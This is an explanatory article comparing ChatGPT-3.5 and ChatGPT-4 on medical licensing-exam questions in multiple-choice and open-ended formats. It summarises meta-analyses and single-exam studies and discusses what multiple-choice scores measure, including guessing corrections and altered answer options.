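# ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 on medical questions: multiple-choice and open-ended results compared

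## The two chatbots and the two kinds of question

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It answers users' questions with a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Doctors and medical educators soon began testing it on medical students' exam questions. When OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, many of them gave the same questions to both versions and published a comparison. Their papers usually call the versions ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. The comparisons used two kinds of question, and a version that does better on one kind may not do better on the other. Most used multiple-choice questions, where the model picks the right answer from a list. A smaller number used open-ended questions, where the model has to write its own answer and someone has to judge it.

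### What OpenAI disclosed about the models

At launch, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a fine-tuned model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Fine-tuning is further training after the main round. People ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

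GPT-4 was built in the same general way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models, trained first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and then on human feedback. Unlike its predecessor, it could take images as well as text. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the make-up of its training data and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of GPT-4's advantage on medical questions comes from a larger network and how much from different or more medical text.

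OpenAI did publish scores. On the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a question bank that American internists use to check their own knowledge, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 53%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. OpenAI also showed people both models' replies to 5,214 prompts from real users, without telling them which model had written which. People preferred GPT-4's reply on 70.2% of the prompts. This comparison is open-ended, but it measures what people liked, not what was correct.

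In the same document, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions before and after training on human feedback, so the stage that shaped its conversation seems to have added little to its exam scores. OpenAI reported no such comparison for written answers. Where an exam had both multiple-choice and written parts, OpenAI wrote a separate prompt for each but merged the results into one score per exam in its main table, which hides any difference between the formats. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the Graduate Record Examination's writing test, which consists only of essays, but this is weak evidence. On the American bar exam, which also includes essays, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

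### Which model a paper tested

OpenAI calls its model GPT-4, but many people, including journalists, call it "ChatGPT-4", as in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. Strictly, ChatGPT-4 is the ChatGPT service running GPT-4. The distinction matters because researchers could use the model through ChatGPT or directly, and the two were not always the same.

The more common route was the website, which showed users little more than a product name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company updated the model behind ChatGPT four times between 15 December 2022 and 13 February 2023, once specifically to improve its factual accuracy and mathematics. Studies that tested "ChatGPT" in December and February therefore tested slightly different models. GPT-4 arrived on 14 March 2023 for paying subscribers only, and free accounts stayed on GPT-3.5. Subscribers could soon switch on web browsing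 as well, and an answer looked up online is poor evidence of what the model learned in training. One contributor to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, wrote that from November 2023 the "GPT-4" on the website was really some version of GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper model. This is a user's claim, not OpenAI's, but "ChatGPT-4" in a 2024 paper may mean GPT-4 Turbo. Unannounced changes to the service make it even less certain which model a study tested.

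The other route was the API (application programming interface), through which a researcher's own software sends questions straight to a model. Here OpenAI offered dated versions. The four digits at the end of most of their names are a month and a day, so that `gpt-4-0613` is the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023. The bare name `gpt-4` was only a pointer to one of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's page on the withdrawal of old models, gives these dates for the main text models:

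| Dated model | Family | Shutdown date in the API |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 September 2024 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 September 2024 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 September 2026 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0314` | GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0613` | GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |
| `gpt-4-0125-preview` | GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026 |
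| `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | GPT-4 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |

A dated model name identifies exactly which model answered the questions, but when a paper gives only "ChatGPT-4" and the month of testing, readers have to guess the model from the release notes.

OpenAI removed both models from the website well before it removed them from the API. It replaced GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and GPT-4 with GPT-4o on 30 April 2025. It set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models in the API. Four days after that date, Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that the shutdown had taken effect and named `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-4-turbo` among the models affected. Batista did not mention GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is missing from the list of pending shutdowns that OpenAI published in November, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule. OpenAI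 says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Without such an arrangement, nobody can now rerun the original comparisons.

### Exam questions with and without options

Most of the questions in these studies come from medical licensing exams, which medical graduates must pass before they are allowed to practise, or from practice material for those exams. The most common exam in the English-language literature is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. Step 1 covers the basic sciences in 280 multiple-choice questions, and students usually take it about halfway through medical school. Step 2 covers clinical knowledge of diagnosis, prognosis and what to do next. Step 3 covers the management of patients and is usually taken at the end of the first year of hospital training. Step 1 has been pass/fail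 since 2022, while Steps 2 and 3 report a score on a scale from 1 to 300. That scale is not a percentage, so a model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, does not translate directly into a pass or a fail.

A typical question looks like this:

> A 34-year-old woman has lost 6 kg in three months although she is eating more than usual. She complains of palpitations and a tremor. Her pulse is 112 beats per minute, her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged, and her eyes protrude.
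>
> What is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Toxic multinodular goitre
> B. Graves' disease
> C. Subacute thyroiditis
> D. Phaeochromocytoma
> E. Panic disorder

The description of the patient is the stem, the sentence that asks about her is the lead-in, and the five lettered answers are the options. The correct answer is Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition that overstimulates the thyroid. The other four are distractors, wrong options that the question's writer chose because they look plausible. All four can cause palpitations, and two are also thyroid disorders, but the patient's protruding eyes distinguish Graves' disease from them.

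Here is the same question in open-ended form:

> A 34-year-old woman has lost 6 kg in three months despite eating more than usual. She complains of palpitations and a tremor. Her pulse is 112 beats per minute, her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged, and her eyes protrude. What is the most likely diagnosis?

Removing the answer options changes the task, even though the medicine is the same. With the options, a model that recognises only that the patient has an overactive thyroid can narrow five candidates to three, which gives it a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Without them, the same model might answer "hyperthyroidism", the general term for an overactive thyroid. That is true of this patient but less specific than the answer in the key, so someone has to decide whether it earns the mark.

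Papers use the word "open-ended" for at least three different things, and the thyroid patient can illustrate each of them.

The example just above is an exam question with its options removed. It still has one official answer, so its score can be compared with the multiple-choice score for the same question. Some questions have to be reworded when the options are removed, because a lead-in that begins "Which of the following" no longer makes sense.

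**A free-response case** is open-ended from the start. It gives information about the patient in stages and asks for reasoning at each one. The first stage might give only the weight loss and the palpitations, and ask for a list of possible diagnoses and the tests that would distinguish them. A later stage gives the blood results and asks for a treatment plan. Graders mark the answers against a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses marks, and a response can be partly right.

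**A question a doctor might ask** comes from practice rather than an exam, such as how to choose between tablets and radioactive iodine for a woman with Graves' disease who hopes to become pregnant. There is often no official answer key. Specialists rate the reply, commonly on a scale for accuracy or completeness.

A score of 80% in the first kind of study means that 80% of the answers matched a key. In a study of doctors' questions, it may mean that specialists gave the replies 80% of the available points, or that they found 80% of the replies acceptable. An average of these scores, labelled "open-ended performance", has no clear meaning.

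### How a typical comparison runs

A clinician with no programming experience can use the method, which helps explain why there are so many of these studies. Details vary, but the usual protocol is roughly as follows.

1. The researcher opens a new chat for each question, so that earlier questions and replies cannot influence the next answer.
2. The researcher pastes in the stem and the lead-in, and for a multiple-choice question the options too. Some add an instruction, such as a request for a single letter.
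3. The researcher copies the reply into a spreadsheet, ideally with the date and the name of the model.
4. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher compares the chosen letter with the official key. For open-ended ones, one or more graders read the reply and mark it.
5. The researcher repeats the procedure with the other version and works out each one's accuracy.

The website complicated some of these steps. Until August 2023, a subscriber's new chat went back to GPT-3.5 by default, as OpenAI acknowledged when it changed this. A researcher who followed the first step therefore had to select GPT-4 again for every question, and one who forgot would have recorded GPT-3.5's answer as GPT-4's. From July 2023, subscribers could send GPT-4 only 40 messages every three hours, so 280 questions, the length of USMLE Step 1, used up seven of these allowances. ChatGPT did not accept images until late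 September 2023, so earlier studies on the website had to leave out questions that depend on an X-ray or a photograph, or ask them without the picture.

In its own MMLU tests, OpenAI put five worked examples before each question, whereas a clinician who pastes a question into an empty chat normally gives none. Such differences can change a score, which is one reason to compare the two versions within a study before comparing scores across studies.

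### The version gap and the format gap

Two chatbot versions and two question formats give four possible scores on any set of questions. The letters *a* to *d* in the table below stand for those scores in per cent.

| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-3.5** | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* |
| **ChatGPT-4** | *c* | *d* | *c* − *d* |
| **Version gap** | *c* − *a* | *d* − *b* | |

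The version gap is ChatGPT-4's score minus ChatGPT-3.5's on the same questions in the same format. The format gap is one model's multiple-choice score minus its open-ended score on the same questions. Both gaps are in percentage points. OpenAI reported that the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, scored 75% and 53% on the internists' question bank, a version gap of 22 points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT-3.5 scores 55% with options and 40% without, and ChatGPT-4 scores 75% and 65%. The version gap is then 20 points in multiple-choice form and 25 points in open-ended form. The format gap is 15 points for the older version and 10 for the newer. The newer version's lead grows by 5 points when the options go, and the loss of the options costs it 5 points less than it costs the older one. These are the same 5 points, and a little algebra shows that the two differences must always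 agree:

(*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *a*) = (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)

To find out whether ChatGPT-4's lead depends on the format, a study needs to test both versions in both formats on the same set of questions. Few studies do this. Most use only multiple-choice questions, while others use only open-ended ones or test a single version in both formats. Taking the missing scores from another paper is unsafe because its questions may be harder, and the difference in difficulty would then look like an effect of format.

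## How far ChatGPT-4 leads on multiple-choice questions

Most comparisons of the two versions used multiple-choice exams. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, searched the literature up to 29 March 2024 and found 45 studies that had tested ChatGPT on national medical licensing exams from 17 countries and regions. In their meta-analysis, which combined results from separate studies into one estimate for each version, GPT-3.5 answered 58% of the multiple-choice questions correctly (95% confidence interval 53% to 63%) and GPT-4 answered 81% (78% to 84%). GPT-4's 23-point lead is close to the 22 points OpenAI reported on the internists' question bank. Some of the studies, such as one on a Peruvian exam, had also asked open-ended questions, but the team left those scores out of the averages.

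GPT-4 passed or performed satisfactorily in 26 of the 29 studies that tested it, and GPT-3.5 in 10 of 26. Part of this difference arises because the American, German and Chinese exams all require roughly 60% correct answers, and GPT-3.5 averages just below that. A slightly better model would have passed many more exams, so the pass counts are a poor measure of the gap in scores. GPT-4 also outscored medical students in 13 of 17 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 in 4 of 14.

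### What pooling does to the 23 points

Only 14 of the 45 studies tested both versions. The meta-analysis averaged GPT-3.5's results over 25 studies and GPT-4's over 29, so at least 11 studies counted only towards the GPT-3.5 average and at least 15 only towards the GPT-4 average. The 23-point gap is therefore a difference between averages over partly different exams, and may differ from GPT-4's average lead on the same exams.

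Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by exactly 25 points on every exam, scoring 85% against 60% on easy exams and 65% against 40% on hard ones. If researchers test GPT-3.5 on one easy exam and two hard ones, and GPT-4 on two easy exams and one hard one, GPT-3.5 averages 46.7% and GPT-4 averages 78.3%, an apparent lead of nearly 32 points. If the two models swap sets of exams, the apparent lead is about 18 points.

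The real data show little sign of a distortion that large. Liu and colleagues list three exams on which the same researchers tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the original language. GPT-4 led by 24 points on the Spanish exam, 25 on the Polish one and 28 on a set of 100 Chinese questions.

A more serious limit on the pooled figures is how much the exams differ. The I² statistic, the estimated share of variation between studies that is not due to chance, was 95% for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4. The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty in the average, so scores on new exams would often fall outside the 78% to 84% interval. GPT-4 scored 52% on a Korean exam with questions on traditional Korean medicine. It scored above 90% on only two tests, one of them a perfect score on just 20 questions from a British exam.

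### The gap exam by exam

Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published the largest test on official American material within weeks of GPT-4's release. For *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) bought two sets of USMLE practice questions from the board that helps run the exam. With five worked examples before each question, GPT-4 scored 87% and GPT-3.5 scored 54% on the 2,173 Self-Assessment questions. On the 376 Sample Exam questions, they scored 87% and 59%. The team reported an improvement of more than 30 points on both sets, but their Sample Exam scores differ by 28 points.

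Both models answered through the API and could give only a single letter, so neither could reason in writing before choosing. They also received only text, although about one question in seven referred to a picture or graph. GPT-4 still answered 70% of those questions correctly in the Self-Assessment, often because the rest of the case pointed to the answer. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was 26 points on the questions with a missing picture or graph and 34 points on the others.

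Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as it was before its training on human feedback. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the released model, whereas OpenAI had found no difference on its own set of exams. The training seems to have slightly reduced GPT-4's accuracy on medical questions, so it cannot explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. GPT-4's confidence also matched its accuracy better than GPT-3.5's did. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence.

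*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* (Meyer, Riese and Streichert, 2024) used 937 questions from three sittings of the German medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 scored 58% and passed one sitting. GPT-4 scored 85%, passed all three and did better than at least 92% of the students each time. On the 834 questions that didn't require a picture, GPT-4 correctly answered 256 that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and missed 38 that GPT-3.5 had got right, a net gain of 26 percentage points. Those 38 questions were about one in thirteen of the ones GPT-3.5 had answered correctly.

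The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Brazil. *Comparative Performance of Medical Students, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0* (Rodrigues Alessi, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions on 333 questions from the Progress Test, a national exam for medical students. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 68.4% and ChatGPT-4 scored 87.2%. ChatGPT-4 correctly answered 81 questions that ChatGPT-3.5 had missed, and missed 19 that ChatGPT-3.5 had answered correctly. The paper reports that the overall difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but a split of 81 to 19 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

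The gap of about 28 points in *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* (Knoedler, Alfertshofer and colleagues, 2024) needs more caution, because the two models' scores come from different sets of questions. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 56.9% on 1,840 practice questions for USMLE Step 3 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. ChatGPT-4 answered only a subset of 229, because GPT-4 messages were then capped at 25 every three hours, and scored 84.7%. Knoedler and colleagues say they matched the sets for content and difficulty, but 103 of ChatGPT-3.5's questions concerned the endocrine system and only one of ChatGPT-4's did. The paper does not give ChatGPT-3.5's score on the same 229 questions, which would make for a clean comparison. A mismatch of this kind could change the gap by some points, but is unlikely to account for most of it.

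Both versions scored much lower on an exam for specialists. Sakai, Maeda and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT in Board Examinations for Specialists*, tested them on 500 text questions from five past board exams of the Japanese Ophthalmological Society. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and ChatGPT-4 scored 45.8%, while human candidates, who have finished four years of specialist training, averaged 65.7%. Many questions asked for two or three correct options, which makes a lucky guess less likely. The Japanese language does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because ChatGPT-3.5 scored 51% and ChatGPT-4 scored 80% on Japan's general licensing exam in a study by Takagi and colleagues, as reported in *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, a later paper on a Spanish exam.

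Three other studies gave the same questions to successive models. *ChatGPT-4 Omni Performance in USMLE Disciplines and Clinical Skills* (Bicknell, Butler and colleagues, 2024) used 750 practice questions for Steps 1 and 2. *Evaluating the performance of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the Chinese licensing exams of 2020 and 2021. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* (Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues, 2026) used a Japanese exam for dental radiologists.

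| Exam | Questions | ChatGPT-3.5 (%) | ChatGPT-4 (%) | Version gap (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Self-Assessment | 2,173 | 53.6 | 86.7 | 33.0 | Nori and colleagues |
| USMLE Sample Exam | 376 | 58.8 | 86.7 | 27.9 | Nori and colleagues |
| USMLE Step 3 practice | 1,840 and 229 | 56.9 | 84.7 | 27.8 (different sets) | Knoedler and colleagues |
| USMLE Steps 1 and 2 practice | 750 | 60.0 | 81.1 | 21.1 | Bicknell and colleagues |
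| German licensing exam | 937 | 58.5 | 85.0 | 26.5 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Polish licensing exam | 585 | 54.8 | 79.6 | 24.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Spanish licensing exam | 182 | 63.2 | 86.8 | 23.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Chinese licensing exam, two years | 1,200 | 50.7 | 73.5 | 22.8 | Luo and colleagues |
| Brazilian Progress Test | 333 | 68.4 | 87.2 | 18.8 | Rodrigues Alessi and colleagues |
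| Japanese ophthalmology boards | 500 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 23.4 | Sakai and colleagues |
| Japanese dental radiology boards | 149 | 40.3 | 67.8 | 27.5 | Takeshita and colleagues |

The gaps come from unrounded scores, and the Chinese row adds up the correct answers from both years.

ChatGPT-4's lead varies less than ChatGPT-3.5's scores, which range from 22% to 68%, while the lead stays between 19 and 33 points. Similar leads can correspond to quite different reductions in errors. On the German exam, ChatGPT-4 made 141 errors compared with ChatGPT-3.5's 389, or nearly two-thirds fewer. On the ophthalmology boards, it made only 30% fewer errors (271 compared with 388) and still got more than half of the questions wrong.

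### What widens or narrows the gap

Both versions do worse on questions that students find hard. Liu and colleagues found this effect in seven of the eight studies that had examined it. It is less clear whether the gap between the two versions also changes with difficulty. AMBOSS rates its questions from one to five hammers, and Knoedler and colleagues found a statistically significant lead for ChatGPT-4 only up to three. ChatGPT-4 was still ahead at four and five hammers, but AMBOSS reserves five for the hardest 5% of its questions. A representative subset of 229 questions would contain about 11 of those, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

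Other results suggest that GPT-4 keeps its lead on hard questions. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of work by Takagi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 answered only a third of the difficult questions on the Japanese licensing exam correctly. GPT-4 scored 40 percentage points higher on those questions, a larger lead than on the exam as a whole. Bicknell and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of students who answered each question correctly. The odds of a correct answer rose with that share at almost the same rate for both versions, so GPT-4 was about as sensitive to difficulty as GPT-3.5.

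Question length seems to have affected GPT-3.5's results but not GPT-4's. Both of the GPT-3.5 studies that Liu and colleagues found on this point reported worse results on longer questions, and none of the three GPT-4 studies did. But the effect is small. In the AMBOSS test, the questions that ChatGPT-3.5 got right averaged 1,062 characters and those it got wrong averaged 1,100. The correlation was −0.069, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was statistically significant because there were 1,840 questions. ChatGPT-4 was tested on only 229, too few for an equally weak effect to reach significance.

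**Language.** Some of ChatGPT-4's lead outside English reflects a better command of the language rather than a better knowledge of medicine. The best evidence comes from researchers who gave both versions the same exam in both the original language and English. In the three such cases that Liu and colleagues list, translation into English helped GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4, narrowing the gap from 24 to 21 points on the Spanish exam, from 25 to 19 on the Polish one, and from 28 to 10 on the 100 Chinese questions. On the Chinese questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 56% to 76% and GPT-4 from 84% to 86%. On another exam, with 1,105 questions, translation raised GPT-3.5's score from 36% to about 62%, but the researchers did not test GPT-4.

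Translated exams are better evidence on the effect of language than exams from different countries, because translation keeps the medical content fixed. Exams from different countries also differ in difficulty and in the laws and customs their answers depend on. On a Japanese exam, for instance, ChatGPT chose euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan. Comparing countries gives the opposite result from the translated exams. In the same meta-analysis, GPT-4 averaged 86% on exams from English-speaking countries and 80% on others in their original language, while GPT-3.5 averaged 57% and 58%, so the gap was wider in English (29 points against 22).

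**Specialty.** Single studies report that GPT-4's lead varies widely between subjects, but other studies rarely find the same pattern. On the German exam, GPT-4 led by 11 points in psychiatry, where GPT-3.5 was already good, and by 43 points in surgery. Meyer and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had first tuned ChatGPT for mental health and later for surgery and internal medicine, in response to demand. They had no evidence of this from OpenAI, and the two groups contained only 54 and 44 questions. The two subjects differed much less in the American practice questions of Bicknell and colleagues, where GPT-4 led by 23 points in psychiatry and 28 in surgery.

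GPT-4's lead was widest in obstetrics and gynaecology in both the American set (36 points) and the Brazilian one (30 points), but in gynaecology on the German exam it was only 12 points. In physiology, GPT-3.5 did slightly better, answering 13 of the 24 American questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 12. With groups this small, a few answers can make a model look strong or weak in a specialty.

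**Information in the question.** In tests by Nori and colleagues without worked examples, GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on PubMedQA, 75% to 72%. Each PubMedQA question gives the model a medical research abstract and asks for a yes, no or maybe answer. One plausible reason for the small gap is that the abstract supplies much of the knowledge a model would have to recall in an exam. The evidence for this is weak, because adding worked examples lowered GPT-3.5's score to 60% and widened the gap to 14 points.

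Exam questions contain mostly relevant facts, whereas patients and doctors also make small talk. In *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT’s medical counsel?*, Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024) tested whether small talk would worsen the answers of a model that receives a consultation as input. They collected everyday sentences from 35 people online, about things like coffee with friends or a bicycle ride to the park, and inserted one after every sentence of 122 USMLE Step 3 questions. They asked each question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

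With small talk added to the questions, ChatGPT-3.5's score across both formats fell from 66.8% to 56.6%. Most of the drop came from the open-ended format, where it fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. Its multiple-choice score fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, a difference of four questions that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT-4 stayed at 83.6% on multiple choice, and its open-ended score did not change either. The multiple-choice gap grew from 11 to 15 points, which is too small a change to rely on. The researchers also told ChatGPT-3.5 to pick out the relevant facts before answering, but its multiple-choice score on the questions with small talk fell further, to 62.3%.

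Without small talk, Safrai and colleagues found a surprisingly small gap of 11 points. Nori and colleagues had used questions from the same official Sample Exam and found a gap of 31 points on Step 3 without worked examples. Most of the difference comes from the older model's score, which was 58% in the test by Nori and colleagues and 72% in the later one. Nori and colleagues included questions with missing pictures and allowed only a single letter as an answer, while Safrai and colleagues let the model write a full reply. OpenAI had also updated its models between the two tests. Any of these differences could explain part of the 20-point discrepancy, which is large enough to suggest that the gap on an exam is not a fixed property of the two models.

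### The same exams with newer models

More recent models have come close to a perfect score on general licensing questions. Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, last updated in April 2026, ranks models on a public set of American licensing-exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0% and GPT-5 96.3%. The first two figures are close to the pooled averages of 2024, although GPT-4 Turbo is a later model than the GPT-4 used in most early studies. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also scored 96.3% on 793 questions from two years of Japan's general licensing exam, including questions with pictures.

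Models have more room to improve on specialist exams than on the American questions. On the dental radiology questions, Takeshita and colleagues measured 67.8% accuracy for GPT-4 in October 2023 and 76.5% for GPT-5 in September 2025. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, which four specialists had to agree on because the examining society does not publish its answers. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the American questions because almost all recent ones score above 95%.

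## What a multiple-choice score measures

GPT-4's average of 81% on licensing exams means it picked the right option on about four in five questions. It could have reached those answers in several ways, some of which would not help a doctor, who has no list of options to choose from. The case of the woman with the overactive thyroid shows how these ways differ.

A model may choose Graves' disease because it associates the evenly enlarged thyroid and protruding eyes with that disease, in which case it would have named the disease without seeing the options. It may also reach the answer by ruling out the other options, since a multinodular goitre is lumpy, subacute thyroiditis usually makes the gland painful, and neither panic disorder nor a phaeochromocytoma (usually a tumour of the adrenal gland) enlarges the thyroid. That leaves only Graves' disease, even if the model has no information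 about it.

Cueing requires even less medical knowledge. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, a study of medical students, defines it as answering from cues in the question or the options rather than from knowledge of the content. Three of the five options here are thyroid disorders, which hints that the answer is a thyroid disorder, even without the patient's details. A model that guesses at random still has a one-in-five chance of being right.

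Educators questioned multiple-choice tests for students before ChatGPT existed. In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) objected that real patients do not come with a list of choices, and that choosing from a list might not test a student's knowledge.

A chatbot's score also depends on whether it gives its answer in a usable form. *Accuracy of ChatGPT on Medical Questions in the National Medical Licensing Examination* reports a test on 292 questions from Japan's licensing exam. GPT-3.5 at first picked several options or none on 47 questions, and GPT-4 did so on 18. When the researchers asked again, mostly by adding an instruction to choose one option, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 102 to 125 and GPT-4's from 227 to 237. GPT-4's lead shrank from 43 to 38 percentage points, although neither model's medical knowledge had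 changed.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. Meditron3-70B, a specialised medical model, averaged 17% when the instructions included a sample answer, and 56% when the team removed the sample and restricted the output to permitted answers. The models they examined tended to favour whichever letter the sample contained.

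### The correction for guessing

A standard formula tries to remove the lucky guesses from a score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *m* options on all the others. Its score *p* is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*)

Corrected for guessing among five options, GPT-3.5's pooled score of 58% becomes (0.58 − 0.20)/0.80, or 47.5%, and GPT-4's 81% becomes 76.3%. The gap grows by a quarter, from 23 points to about 29, because the formula subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides by 0.8. With four options, it grows by a third, to about 31 points. GPT-4 gets 55% fewer questions wrong than GPT-3.5, and the estimated number it can't answer without guessing is also 55% lower.

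The formula treats each answer as either known or a blind guess, but a model may also eliminate some options and guess among the rest. Let *s* be its chance of being right when the answer is not known, so that *k* = (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). If both versions could always narrow five options to two, *s* would be one half, and the pooled scores would correspond to 16% known for GPT-3.5 and 62% for GPT-4, a gap of 46 points. If only GPT-4 could do this and GPT-3.5 guessed blindly, the figures would be 47.5% and 62%, a gap of less than 15 points. The corrected gap therefore depends heavily on each version's *s*, which cannot be determined from an exam score alone.

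The assumption of blind guessing also fails when a model strongly favors a wrong answer, because it then scores lower than a blind guesser would. GPT-3.5 was overconfident in the tests by Nori and colleagues.

Blind guessing is rare among medical students too. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, found that an average of 1% of students chose the least popular distractor in each question. Blind guessers would spread evenly over the options, so this share is a rough ceiling on how many students got the right answer by blind guessing.

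### Questions with several correct answers

Some exam questions require selecting more than one option. Five options form ten pairs, so a blind guess at a pair is right one time in ten. If the number of correct options isn't given, there are 31 possible combinations. Eliminating one or two options also helps less, because several combinations remain.

*Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4* (Hsieh, Hsieh and Lin, 2024) used 1,375 questions from eight years of Taiwan's board exam for plastic surgeons. On the 985 questions with one correct answer, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 48% and ChatGPT-4 scored 66%. On the 390 with several correct answers, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 23% and ChatGPT-4 scored 43%. ChatGPT-4's score was nearly double ChatGPT-3.5's on the harder type, but its lead in points was similar on both types (18 and 20). If the single-answer questions had five options, correcting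 for guessing would widen the gap on them to about 23 points. ChatGPT-4's advantage on this exam therefore does not seem to come from better guessing.

The questions still listed every option, though Hsieh and colleagues took the result as a sign of progress on open-ended questions. They also re-entered a question whenever either version of ChatGPT chose one option when several were correct, or several when only one was, so the scores leave out some failures to follow instructions.

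A Japanese exam gave a different picture. Takeshita and colleagues sorted their 149 dental radiology questions, all with five options, by how many the candidate had to choose:

| What the question asks for | Questions | Blind guess (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gap, GPT-4 minus GPT-3.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 81 | 20 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 40.7 |
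| Two correct answers | 41 | 10 | 46.3 | 51.2 | 78.0 | 4.9 |
| Three correct answers | 8 | 10 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 12.5 |
| All correct answers, number not given | 19 | 3 | 21.1 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 26.3 |

GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 41 points on questions with one correct answer, but by only 5 points (two questions) on those with two. The difference is probably too large to be pure chance, but the two types of question also cover different topics. GPT-3.5 scored slightly better on the two-answer questions than on the single-answer ones, which suggests that they were not harder in every respect. Across all 68 questions with more than one answer, GPT-4 led by 12 points. The Taiwanese exam has nearly six times as many such questions, and GPT-4's lead does not narrow on them, so it would be rash to conclude that the lead generally disappears on questions of this kind.

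The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is just as uneven. Both models answered 67 of the 81 single-answer questions correctly, but GPT-5 scored 27 points higher on the pairs. A test with only single-answer questions would have shown no improvement.

### Changing the options

Changing the options and leaving the rest of the question alone tests more directly how much the options contribute. Lasik and colleagues ran the largest such test. They collected more than 38,000 questions, some in English translation, from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, and could alter about two-thirds of them. They tested 21 models that anyone can download, but not GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

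Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1 and 3" or "2, 3 and 4". A candidate who knows that statement 2 is false can rule out every combination that contains it. The team removed the combinations, so the model had to name exactly the set of true statements. They also removed options such as "C and D are correct" and asked for all the correct answers. They replaced the right answer in other questions with "None of the answers is correct" and made some questions fully open-ended.

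These are the scores of two general-purpose models on the Polish-language version of the final exam for medical graduates, with and without each alteration:

| Alteration | Qwen3.5-122B, original (%) | Altered (%) | Llama-3.3-70B, original (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the true statements | 84.0 | 62.8 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Name all correct answers | 82.5 | 55.3 | 71.5 | 56.5 |
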